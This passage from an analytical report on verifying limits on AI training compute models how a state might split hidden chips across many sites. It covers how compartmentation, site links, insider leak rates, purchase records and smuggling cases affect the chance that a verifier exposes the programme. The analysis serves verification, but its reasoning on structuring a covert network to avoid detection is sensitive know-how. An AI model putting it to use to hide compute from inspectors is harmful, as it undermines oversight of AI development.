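As the state splits its chips among more sites, the total chance of exposure falls at first and then rises. In practice, this depends on how quickly a site becomes less visible as it shrinks. If a site with a tenth of the chips were a tenth as easy to find, ten of them together would be about as exposed as the original, and splitting would gain the state nothing. The total falls only when visibility drops faster than size. Koopmanschap and Barten's account of cooling equipment supports such a drop somewhere around 10 MW, but they give no detection probabilities, so how far the total falls and how many sites minimize it are guesses.

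New sources of information help a verifier most at intermediate numbers of sites, where the chance of exposure dips. A satellite may be enough to find one giant site, and so many people may know about a network of a thousand sites that someone talks. Between these extremes, imagery is much less useful, and too few people know about the network for leaks to make up the difference.

### One exposed site is not an exposed programme

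If each of 100 sites has an independent 2% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that none is exposed is 0.98^100, or 13%, so the verifier has an 87% chance of confirming at least one. On average it confirms two. The binomial formula, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of tries, shows how quickly the verifier's chance of success falls as the number of sites it must confirm rises.

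| Sites confirmed in a year | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 87% |
| At least 3 | 32% |
| At least 5 | 5% |
| At least 10 | 0.003% |

The number of confirmed sites needed to expose the programme depends as much on politics as on statistics. A state might blame one or two rented units on a careless company, but that excuse would hardly explain five units with the same equipment and the same source of money. A state that can withstand the loss of a few sites may care little about the 87% figure.

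Dependence between sites lowers the chance in this table of losing at least one site and raises the chance of losing many. If the 100 sites share an unknown rate of exposure that follows a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and a mean of 2% a year, the chance of losing at least one falls from 87% to 55%, while the chance of losing ten or more rises from about 1 in 29,000 to about 1 in 27. Shared discipline gives the state more years without an exposure, but when discipline breaks down, it does so at every site, and the verifier may receive many reports at once.

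The difference between a site and a programme also affects the leak rate. If the rate counts everyone who talks, an analyst must multiply it by the fraction of reports that lead to a confirmed programme. That fraction may be smaller for a network of small sites, where finding one address is weaker evidence of a programme. Suppose half of all reports are enough to expose a programme with one large site, but only a tenth are enough when there are a thousand small ones. In the worked example, the chance of exposure then falls from 22% to 11% for the large site and from 96% to 28% for the small ones. Spreading the programme across many sites still helps the verifier, but much less than before.

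### Links through which one site reveals others

The near-zero chance of confirming ten sites depends on every site being found separately. In practice a technician may know several addresses, and an invoice may list more. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, provide a way to include such links. Their subject is criminal organisations whose members hold compromising information about one another. If Bob holds Ann's information and the police catch Bob, they catch Ann as well. Each member therefore has a "vulnerability set" made up of that member and everyone whose capture would lead to them, directly or through intermediaries. With α for the chance that the police find a given person directly, the chance that they reach a particular member is

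1 − ∏(1 − α)

where the symbol ∏ means multiplying together the values of 1 − α for everyone in the set.

The same formula works for sites. In the next table, each of the 100 sites still has a 2% chance of direct exposure in a year, and only the links between sites differ. Finding one site in a group leads to all the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given site comes to light | Average number found | At least 1 found | At least 10 found |
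|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 2% | 2 | 87% | 0.003% |
| Pairs | 4% | 4 | 87% | 5% |
| Groups of ten | 18% | 18 | 87% | 87% |
| All linked | 87% | 87 | 87% | 87% |
| Headquarters knows every site, sites know nothing | 3% | 3 | 87% | 1% |

Links between sites barely change the chance of a first discovery, because they matter only after a site has been found. If sites are linked in groups of ten, finding any one leads the verifier to all ten, so exposing a site nearly amounts to exposing the programme. The last row assumes a 1% yearly chance that the headquarters itself is discovered. In that arrangement, the programme's secrecy depends mostly on a few central staff.

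Compartmentation therefore protects a hidden network by lowering N and cutting the links. These two aims can conflict. Travelling repair teams, for example, keep N low, but each member can report enough addresses to establish a pattern.

Real links are less reliable than those in the table. A technician may remember only some addresses, and inspectors may arrive after the state has emptied a building. Suppose each confirmed site leads to an average of r further sites. If r is below 1 and the network is large, the first discovery exposes an average of 1/(1 − r) sites, including the first, which is two sites when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or above, the search can spread through much of the network. A modest improvement in following up leads can therefore expose more sites than a large improvement in finding the first site, particularly when r is close to 1.

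### What theory predicts about a covert network's shape

A state can't simply remove every link. Baccara and Bar-Isaac start from the premise that sharing information makes an organisation work better but also makes it more vulnerable. In their model, members cooperate because others hold information about them and could use it to punish them. When all members are about equally likely to be caught, the organisation does best with either no links or separate pairs. When the risks differ widely, the best arrangement is a hierarchy around the one or two members who are hardest to catch.

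One of the paper's examples is an organisation with four members, A, B, C and D. The police catch A and B with probability 1/4 each, and C and D with a higher probability β each. The organisation loses 2 for every member caught and gains 1 for every member linked to someone else. A and B should always be linked to each other. Linking C to D adds an expected loss of 2β(1 − β), and linking C to the pair A and B adds 7/8·(1 − β). The first loss is smaller when β is below 7/16, so the best structure is two pairs. Above that, C and D are so likely to be caught that each is safer linked to A or B than to the other. This suggests that similar small computing sites would form small separate groups, while a network with a few very secure facilities and many weak ones would depend on the secure ones.

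Baccara and Bar-Isaac also find that police who spread their effort evenly may lead an organisation to split into pairs. Police can sometimes do better by not investigating one member, because this draws the organisation into a less efficient hierarchy. Verifiers should be cautious with this result because it assumes that the police want to reduce cooperation, whereas an inspectorate wants to find sites. It also assumes that the organisation sees how the police divide their effort before it chooses a structure.

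In *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2008) study terrorist organisations that need both secrecy and fast communication. When every member is equally likely to be exposed, they find the best structure is either a star, in which everyone communicates through one centre, or a complete network, in which everyone is in direct contact. Which is better depends on how likely an outsider is to detect a communication between two members. When members in important positions are more likely to be exposed than others, the best structure is a network divided into cells.

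*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes the measure behind such results as secrecy multiplied by information. Secrecy can be taken as the average share of the network that stays hidden after one member is exposed. Information is highest, at 1, when every member can reach every other directly. Suppose a network has ten sites, and exposing one always reveals those in direct contact with it. A complete network, in which every site is in contact with every other, scores 1 for information and 0 for secrecy, so its product is 0. A star, in which one central site is in contact with all the others and they have no other contacts, scores 0.56 for information and 0.72 for secrecy, so its product is 0.40. If exposing a site reveals each of its contacts only one time in ten, the complete network has the higher product, 0.81 compared with 0.49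 for the star.

That measure covers only the sites directly linked to the first one discovered, so it makes a star network seem safer than it is. Inspectors who find an outer site and trace its contact to the centre can go on to the other eight. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's formula also includes indirect links, which is closer to how an investigation works. Links matter more in distributed training, because sites working on one model have to exchange updates and so can't be wholly separate. But Rahman thinks an evader could make that traffic hard to trace, so shared staff and suppliers may be more useful links for a verifier.

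This theory does not justify assuming that a hidden network has a particular shape. Crossley, writing about terrorist and criminal networks, notes that early research expected the need for secrecy to produce certain structures, but studies of real networks found considerable variation. A verifier could also expose a computing programme without stopping most of its sites. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) found that structures which balance secrecy and information hold up well when the authorities remove their best-connected members.

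### Is the risk proportional to the number of sites?

Rahman claims that a distributed operation has an attack surface proportional to its node count. This is true if "attack surface" means the number of places where something could go wrong. It is a much stronger claim if it means that the chance of exposure grows in proportion to the number of sites. For leaks by staff, the chance grows that way only if site crews far outnumber everyone else and the expected number of leaks is well below 1. The worked example never meets both conditions at once. At 400 sites, crews make up five-sixths of the staff, but the expected number of leaks is already 1.44.

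If risk were proportional to the number of sites, doubling the sites would double the chance of exposure.

| Change in the number of sites | Change in the chance of a leak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 21.6% to 21.8% | 1.01 |
| 10 to 20 | 24% to 26% | 1.09 |
| 100 to 200 | 42% to 57% | 1.36 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 96% to 99.8% | 1.04 |

At the leak rate assumed above, doubling the number of sites never multiplies the chance of exposure by more than about 1.37. In a small network most of the risk comes from the central staff, and in a large one the chance is already close to 100%. The chance is closer to proportional to the number of sites when people leak less. If the leak rate is 1 in 100,000, doubling the network from 500 to 1,000 sites raises the chance from 16% to 28%, a ratio of 1.73. Proportionality is therefore a fair approximation for a large network of people who rarely leak, and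 a poor one otherwise.

The number of staff per site matters just as much. Rahman proposes that the registration threshold cover a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed. He estimates that this would force an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and he expects the extra sites to make whistleblowing more effective. In his simulations, 34 sites with 16 chips each are enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. With the central staff and leak rate of the worked example, going from 34 sites to 170 raises the chance of a leak over two years from 13% to 43% if each site has a crew of 15, but only from 4% to 5% if technicians just visit (counted as 0.1 people per site). In the second case, the rule would still raise the evader's costs but would add few potential witnesses.

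Counting only informed people further weakens the link between the number of sites and the risk of exposure. The earlier estimates were 200 informed people for one large site and 300 to 1,200 for a thousand guarded ones. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, the chance of exposure over two years is 4% for the single site and between 6% and 21% for the thousand. Having a thousand times as many sites then multiplies the risk by between 1.5 and about 5.

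## Setting the leak rate for insiders

So far the leak rate p has been a placeholder of 1 in 10,000 a year. There is little evidence for a better figure, and most of it comes from the three exposed American secrets that Grimes used in his 2016 paper on conspiracies.

### Three secrets that came out

The US National Security Agency ran PRISM, a secret programme that collected data on internet users on a huge scale. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men in Alabama who had syphilis. Doctors learned in the 1940s that penicillin cured the disease, but the service withheld the drug from the men. Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the service, gave the story to the press in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, exposed unsound forensic work at the bureau in 1998. A later official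 review found that at least 26 of the bureau's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

To get a leak rate from each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. Setting P to one half in the formula P = 1 − exp(−p·N·T) gives

p = 0.693 / (N·T)

which is 0.693 divided by the number of person-years. His own capped formula gives slightly higher rates.

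| Secret | People counted | Years | Person-years | Grimes's rate, per million person-years | Rate from the uncapped formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 | 3.85 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 | 4.14 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 | 231 |

Grimes wanted to be generous to believers in conspiracy theories, so he tested their claims with the lowest rate, 4.09 leaks per million person-years, or about one leak every 245,000 person-years. He left out the FBI rate, which is 60 times higher.

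The durations depend partly on the choice of start date. Grimes counted the Tuskegee case from 1947, when the study became unethical, and the FBI case from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors. Counting the FBI case from the founding of the laboratory in 1932 would give 66 years and a rate of 21 per million.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that the chance of exposure had reached one half when the secret came out. If it had reached only 10%, the rate would be between six and seven times lower, and if it had reached 90%, more than three times higher. A single case can't give a precise rate, because one unusually early or late leaker changes the answer. Even if all 30,000 NSA employees had known about PRISM, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.14 to 20 per million.

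### The mathematical error

Three days after PLOS One published Grimes's paper, a reader using the name nmrqip pointed out the mistake in the curves for shrinking groups. The reader did so in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a comment on the journal's website. Grimes agreed within hours and published a correction a month later.

The error affects Grimes's estimates for one-off secrets whose keepers gradually die, but not the leak rates, which he calculated for groups of constant size. He originally put the chance of exposure above 5% for groups of about 650 people or more. His correction raised that threshold to 1,328 people for exposure within ten years.

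In the journal's comments, the economist Richard Tol argued that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, replied to critics that there had been no earlier estimates and that Grimes had used the lowest of his three. Bauch's defence works when the aim is to show that a conspiracy of 400,000 people would fail even at a very low leak rate. Tol's objection is more serious for setting p, because an analyst who wants the most likely rate can't simply take the lowest.

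### Guessed headcounts

For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. For Tuskegee, he used the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, although the study belonged to a much smaller division. For the FBI, he used a modern count of forensic staff. He acknowledged that these numbers were probably too high and said he chose them to keep the leak rates low. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts guesswork and suggests that hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known about PRISM.

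If a tenth as many people knew the secret, the estimated leak rate is ten times higher. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the rate is about 410 per million, or 1 in 2,400. If only the 28 hair analysts knew about the FBI's problems, the rate is about 4,400 per million, or 1 in 230.

An analyst must therefore count the same group of people when estimating p and N. Grimes's lowest rate, 4.09 per million people per year, applies to the total staff of an institution. The middle estimate for a thousand guarded sites was 5,250 staff, which gives a 4% chance of a leak over two years. Applying the same rate to only the 300 people who might be informed gives 0.2%. That figure is too low because the rate already allows for uninformed staff, and the smaller headcount excludes them again.

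### Secrets that never came out

All three cases are secrets that failed. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can infer a typical failure rate from such cases, because nobody knows how many similar secrets have survived. If, for every programme like PRISM that leaked, nine others of the same size and length did not, the leak rate would be one per 1.8 million person-years instead of one per 180,000.

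Grimes accepted that his sample might bias the rates upwards, but he thought his large headcounts more than made up for it. He also noted that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. Watergate doesn't help his case, since it is another secret that came out. His point about headcounts is stronger, but nobody knows whether they cancel the bias, because that depends on how many people actually knew and how many secrets remain hidden.

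Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so the study was hidden mainly from the men in it. The FBI case involved bad laboratory practice, not an elaborate plan directed from above. Snowden's disclosure of PRISM took exceptional preparation and personal risk, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee would do. PRISM is the closest of the three to a hidden computing network, because it was a large technical programme that a state deliberately kept secret.

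Another criticism, which Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith, is that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Whitehurst reported misconduct he had taken no part in, and Buxtun learned of the study through his job. Hagen answers on Grimes's behalf that all three counted as insiders because they came from the institutions concerned. The criticism matters less for covert sites, because a person can know about the programme without supporting it. But it suggests that an analyst should count as insiders people who could find out from a colleague or a document, as well as those the state has chosen to tell.

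Later work has added criticism but no new leak data. Grimes's 2021 paper on COVID-19 reused the lowest rate from 2016, converted to a weekly figure. Ross observes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2022) that Grimes treats every employee as a conspirator, and that the argument cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need new members.

### Conscience and grievance

Buxtun and Whitehurst both complained internally before they went outside their organisations. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Buxtun turned to the press because his managers did not take his concerns seriously. Both men had moral objections but leaked only after years of frustration, so a constant yearly leak rate may be too simple. A two-year programme could finish before some of its objectors lose patience.

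Insiders must also know that something is wrong before they can object to it on moral grounds, so publicising the agreement could raise the leak rate as well as the number of informed people. Many insiders may still think their country is right to cheat, particularly if they believe its rivals are cheating too.

The leak rate also depends on whether insiders are professional secret-keepers. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who distinguished such professionals from less discreet political staff. A state could fill a small headquarters with professionals but would struggle to staff a thousand sites with them. Suppose 200 central staff each have a leak rate of 1 in 100,000, and the state adds 1,000 informed guards and technicians with a rate of 1 in 10,000. The average rate rises to about 1 in 12,000, more than eight times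 that of the central staff. Dispersal may therefore raise p as well as N.

### What a reward buys

The largest body of data on paid whistleblowing comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money. The SEC's whistleblower programme received about 26,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, an average of about $2.4 million each, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

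| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | About $158 million |

The SEC's figures don't show whether larger awards bring in more insiders. Tips kept coming in when awards fell by nine-tenths between 2023 and 2025, but the number of tips is a poor measure of how many insiders come forward. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* notes that two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and nearly 7,000 of the 2023 tips. Without these, the total falls slightly, from 12,322 in 2022 to about 11,400 in 2023 and under 11,000 in 2024.

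They can't give a value for p either, because nobody knows how many people were aware of a violation and stayed silent. In 2026 there was one award for every 400 tips. This shows how few reports end in a payment, but it isn't a success rate, because awards often come years after the tip. A verification body that offered rewards should expect most reports to be useless and some to be false.

Congress has considered applying the same model to AI chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations of US chip export controls and let them report anonymously to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces those controls. Rahman reported in May 2026 that the Senate had passed it. A bill must also pass the House and go to the president to become law. The act concerns chips that leave the United States illegally, so it could bring in reports from dealers and shippers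 who supplied a covert network. It would not cover a technician who reports an unauthorised training run, and Rahman proposes a parallel programme for that.

### Private firms and states

Rahman thinks whistleblower programmes work well against private developers but poorly against states. The difference depends on jurisdiction. An American employee who reports an American firm has a legal channel, protection from retaliation and a chance of payment. A government that runs a covert network controls the local police and courts, and can treat a report to foreign inspectors as treason. The same programme would therefore produce different leak rates in the two cases, although Rahman doesn't estimate either.

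His distinction depends on the employer, so some cases may be mixed. A state's network may buy cooling equipment from a foreign manufacturer or hire a private firm to install it. Staff at those companies may live where a foreign reward programme can reach them and the state can't easily punish them. They may know less than the central staff, but an installer who remembers the address and the size of the cooling system can still provide useful information.

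The treaty proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues both rely on some insiders coming forward, but the SEC's reward system would need changes to work under a treaty. The SEC sets an award as a share of the penalty. An international body that catches a state may collect no penalty, so it would need its own fund and a fixed scale of payments. Someone who informs on a powerful government would probably care more about getting out safely and having residence abroad for the whole family than about a share of a penalty.

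Rewards also work better when informants are protected, because a large payment is of little use to someone who expects to be arrested before collecting it. For someone who already wants to talk, an anonymous channel may be enough. Rahman points out that whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and place very little burden on everyone else, so a verifier has good reason to set one up even if it raises p only slightly.

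### Fear, family and recruitment

Fear of punishment lowers the leak rate, but harsh treatment can also turn loyal staff against a programme. Grimes considered the possibility that removing conspirators causes panic among those who remain, and modelled it by letting each person's leak rate rise as fast as the group shrank. If λ is the rate of removal, the expected number of leaks per year is approximately

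p₀·e^(λt) × N₀·e^(−λt) = p₀·N₀

where p₀ and N₀ are the leak rate and headcount at the start. The two effects cancel, so the state gains nothing from the removals. Grimes had no data on how strongly staff react, and a weaker reaction would leave the state better off.

An insider's family can raise or lower the chance of a leak. Relatives abroad give the insider somewhere to go and a private way to pass on information, but the government can punish relatives at home. A state can therefore lower its leak rate by choosing staff with no foreign ties, which is easier for a few hundred central staff than for every electrician and driver.

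Foreign intelligence services don't wait for volunteers. Recruitment fits the formula badly if p has to cover it, because the number of attempts depends on how many officers a service has and whom they can reach, more than on how many people know the secret. It is better to give it a term of its own:

P = 1 − exp(−(p·N + h)·T)

Here h is the expected number of successful recruitments per year. With 200 informed people and a leak rate of 4 per million, the chance that a volunteer comes forward within two years is 0.16%. If foreign services also had a 1 in 20 chance each year of recruiting someone useful, the chance of either happening within two years would be about 10%. This value of h is invented, but recruitment could matter more than voluntary leaks in a small, disciplined programme. A larger network gives recruiters more people to approach, so h probably rises with the number of sites,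 though nobody has measured how fast.

### Insiders under authoritarian governments

None of Grimes's rates comes from an authoritarian state. Robbins notes that all three of Grimes's cases are American and that two come from law enforcement or the security services, where leakers face especially serious consequences. But American whistleblowers can go to a free press, a legislature and independent courts. Someone in a closed state usually has to get the information abroad before anyone can act on it, and some who try will fail.

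Such governments may keep secrets better. Hagen quotes the philosopher Lee Basham, who argues that institutions become more practised at controlling information, and at discrediting or silencing those who disclose it, as they become more powerful. Basham's argument rests on plausibility, and Hagen calls it far from decisive.

People in authoritarian countries do sometimes report to foreign authorities. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* quotes the SEC's list of the countries from which it received the most tips in fiscal 2025, which includes China after Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany. However, those tips concerned possible securities violations, and reporting a company to a foreign regulator is much less dangerous than revealing a secret state programme. Defectors from Iraq's nuclear programme took greater risks,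 but estimating a leak rate from a few known defections would also require a count of everyone who stayed silent.

In a tightly controlled state, p is therefore probably lower than the American cases suggest when uninformed employees are excluded, though nobody can say by how much. The lower rate may not last, because a political crisis or a purge could change the loyalty of many insiders at once.

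### A low, a middle and a high rate

The rates below apply to informed persons and cover voluntary leaks that expose the programme. Each is based on one of Grimes's cases, adjusted for how many people actually knew the secret. The low and middle rates also account for secrets that never came out.

| Rate | Per million person-years | One leak in | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 250,000 person-years | A tenth of NSA staff knew about PRISM, and nine similar secrets held for each that leaked |
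| Middle | 100 | 10,000 person-years | One NSA employee in a hundred knew, and three similar secrets held for each that leaked |
| High | 1,000 | 1,000 person-years | Midway, on a ratio scale, between the FBI rates for 500 and 28 informed people, with no allowance for hidden secrets |

The low rate equals Grimes's most favourable figure only because the two adjustments cancel. It suits a disciplined state whose informed staff have little contact with outsiders, expect severe punishment for leaking and mostly support the programme. An authoritarian state with unusually loyal staff could have an even lower rate.

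The middle rate matches the earlier placeholder. It is a reasonable rate for a state that controls its central staff well but has to rely on ordinary technicians at many sites, some of whom will object or bear a grudge. The shares behind the rate are guesses, and different guesses could easily raise or lower it by a factor of five.

The high rate suits private firms and foreign suppliers, where insiders have a safe way to report, may be rewarded and have less to fear. It could also apply to a state that is losing the loyalty of its staff. It is probably too high for most state programmes, because it comes from the FBI laboratory, which was not built to keep secrets from foreign intelligence services.

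The choice of leak rate affects the estimated chance of exposure more than the number of sites does. The earlier estimates were about 200 insiders for a single large site and up to 1,200 for a thousand guarded sites.

| Rate | Chance of a leak in two years, 200 informed | Chance of a leak in two years, 1,200 informed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 1% |
| Middle | 4% | 21% |
| High | 33% | 91% |

At the low rate, even a thousand sites are unlikely to produce a leak, and a verifier who relied on insiders to come forward would almost certainly hear nothing. At the high rate, a single large site has a one-in-three chance of producing a leak.

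An analyst can apply a different leak rate to each group of insiders. Multiplying each group's rate by its headcount and adding the results gives the expected number of leaks per year, and a small group can account for most of the total. Three hundred informed state employees at the low rate produce 0.0012 expected leaks a year. Thirty informed people at foreign suppliers, at the high rate, produce 0.03, which is 25 times as many. If a state's own staff are as loyal as the low rate implies, a verifier will usually learn more by approaching the companies that sold and installed the equipment.

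## Assessing the trail left by purchases and deliveries

Companies that supply a covert site keep invoices, delivery notes and customs forms, and these records can expose the site even if no employee talks. A form can be useful evidence even if the clerk who filled it in didn't know what the equipment was for, and an analyst may still be able to read it years later. How much dispersal adds to this trail depends on which purchases serve the whole programme and which serve a single site.

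### Which records multiply with the number of sites

A chip order can show how much computing power a state is gathering without showing how many sites it has. A state needs the same 100,000 H100-equivalents whether it divides them among ten sites or a thousand, and one buyer can order them all. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, describes an alleged scheme in which a single company ordered about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

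Every site, however, needs its own premises and power connection. The table groups the main kinds of record by what increases their number, based on a judgement about how organisations usually buy things.

| Record | What it multiplies with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server orders | Chips | Buyer, seller and quantity, but often not the final address |
| Customs entries | Consignments that cross a border | Sender, receiver, declared goods and value |
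| Transformers and cooling units | Sites, though one order can cover many | Electrical capacity and heat load |
| Leases and power connections | Sites | Address, tenant and capacity |
| Payments | Suppliers, plus rent and electricity at each site | Who pays, and whether several sites share a payer |
| Job advertisements | Central staff and site crews | Employer, skills and often the town |
| Tenders and permits | Projects that need public money or approval | Planned size, location and equipment |

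Server deliveries increase with the number of sites, but much more slowly. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If a lorry carries 50 servers, delivering them takes 250 loads, whether they all go to one site or are split evenly among ten. A hundred sites need 300 loads and a thousand need at least 1,000. Using a thousand sites instead of one therefore only about quadruples the deliveries, but it also raises the number of delivery addresses, which inspectors need, from one to a thousand.

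Rahman's claim that the attack surface grows in proportion to the number of sites therefore holds for leases but not for chip orders. Even for leases, counting records can overstate the risk of exposure, because a small site's paperwork, like its cooling equipment, is hard to tell from an ordinary business's.

The two kinds of record fit into one formula. Let q be the chance that the central purchases produce a lead during the life of the programme, and s the chance that the paperwork of any one site does. With k sites, and assuming that the leads arise independently,

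P = 1 − (1 − q)·(1 − s)^k

The next table sets q at 25%, for illustration.

| Sites | Chance of a lead if s is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a lead if s is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 25% |
| 100 | 32% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 32% |

As with a leak at a shared supplier, q sets the minimum risk. The number of sites matters only if there are hundreds of them and their paperwork is at least slightly unusual. Nobody has measured s. Site paperwork may be more useful after a first lead, because an investigator who knows which company pays the rent at one address can look for that company's other leases.

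### The balance of unaccounted chips

An analyst can also start from the total number of chips made and subtract those with known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten did this in July 2026 with data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of this remainder to be traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They take that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

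Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says in the change log of its ownership data that 1 million H100-equivalents is about 5% of its total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

A bound of a million H100-equivalents would rule out a secret stock of five million, but not the 100,000 in the example. Those are 0.5% of the total, and the balance is far less accurate than that. According to the same change log, Epoch AI did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category until April 2026. The mistake inflated that category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

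Errors of this size are likely because nobody outside the industry tracks individual chips. Epoch AI estimates total sales from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, then divides them among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia, for instance, has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

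The balance doesn't show where chips are either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership and excludes location. A state could also hide chips that belong to a well-known company under its control, and these would count as traced. Hidden capacity could therefore exceed the remainder, which bounds only the number of chips whose owner is unknown.

Epoch AI has not published a newer ownership total in the same form, but it has added more detailed estimates. On 30 April 2026 it added a separate category for chips smuggled to China, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference between the ends of that range is thirteen times the size of the example programme. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer data set, built on customs records, that locates computing power by country but not by building. It puts 72% of the AI computing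 power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

The stock is also growing quickly. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the figure Koopmanschap and Barten used for the total stock.

Under an agreement, inspectors could replace these financial estimates with sellers' records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few firms make the essential parts: Taiwan's TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could feasibly count new chips at those firms. Chips that a state bought before the agreement are harder to count, but if the purchase was legal at the time, the seller had no reason to falsify the invoice.

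Suppose sellers' records show that a state received 400,000 H100-equivalents, but its register lists only 300,000. Inspectors would have a strong lead to a hidden programme of 100,000, but they wouldn't know where any of it was. The state could reply that the missing chips had failed or gone abroad. If the state makes its own chips, it also controls the production records, so inspectors would need to be in its factories to make this comparison.

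### What exposed chip smugglers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the resulting smuggling cases are the closest we have to evidence on how large secret purchases are discovered. *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence to China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, in March 2026. In October, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced a second large case in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*. A third case, involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, is based on press reports and import data. The first two cases are based on prosecutors' allegations, and Epoch AI treats the third as even less certain.

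| Case | Volume | Period | Firms and people | What pointed to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million of them sent to China | 2024 to 2025 | Three people charged; one intermediary company and several brokers | The intermediary could not have used what it ordered |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Unclear | One company owner charged | Unclear |
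| Megaspeed | About 50,000 of 136,000 imported chips not found at its sites | 2023 to November 2025 | One company | Imports exceeded the chips counted on site |

It is unclear what first drew investigators to the Supermicro scheme, but prosecutors quoted by Epoch AI say the intermediary, a firm in Southeast Asia, could not store or use the quantities it was buying. A seller or an export official can check for this by comparing an order with the buyer's buildings and power supply. Routine audits are weaker evidence, because the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech*.

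Megaspeed attracted suspicion for a similar reason. It had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This is the same comparison as the worldwide chip balance, applied to one firm, and it works far better at that scale because both numbers come from records of actual equipment. It doesn't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

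The Lui case shows how few people a large purchase may involve. The announcement names one defendant, the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley, and an FBI official said he had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. Two other cases in Epoch AI's list involve H100 chips at about $25,000 each. At that price, $300 million buys 12,000 chips, enough to equip 120 of the smallest sites in the example. Other people must have handled the goods, but many of them may not have known where the goods were going.

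Large orders attract checks. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was big enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia, though Epoch AI lists those chips among those allegedly smuggled. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The example programme would cost far more, about $1.8 billion at the Supermicro scheme's price per H100-equivalent.

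Exposure often came late. According to prosecutors, the $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the public learned of the charges. American export officials had a lead well before the public did, since they had already put a hold on shipments to the intermediary. Epoch AI observes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier deals. A late discovery can still expose the programme to a verifier, but two years of training may be over by then.

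### Permits, contracts and trade data

Operators' own filings exposed some Chinese data centre projects. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a Bloomberg investigation that found permit documents for projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. The operators had told the authorities which restricted chips they intended to use. Completing all 39 centres would take more than 14,000 servers.

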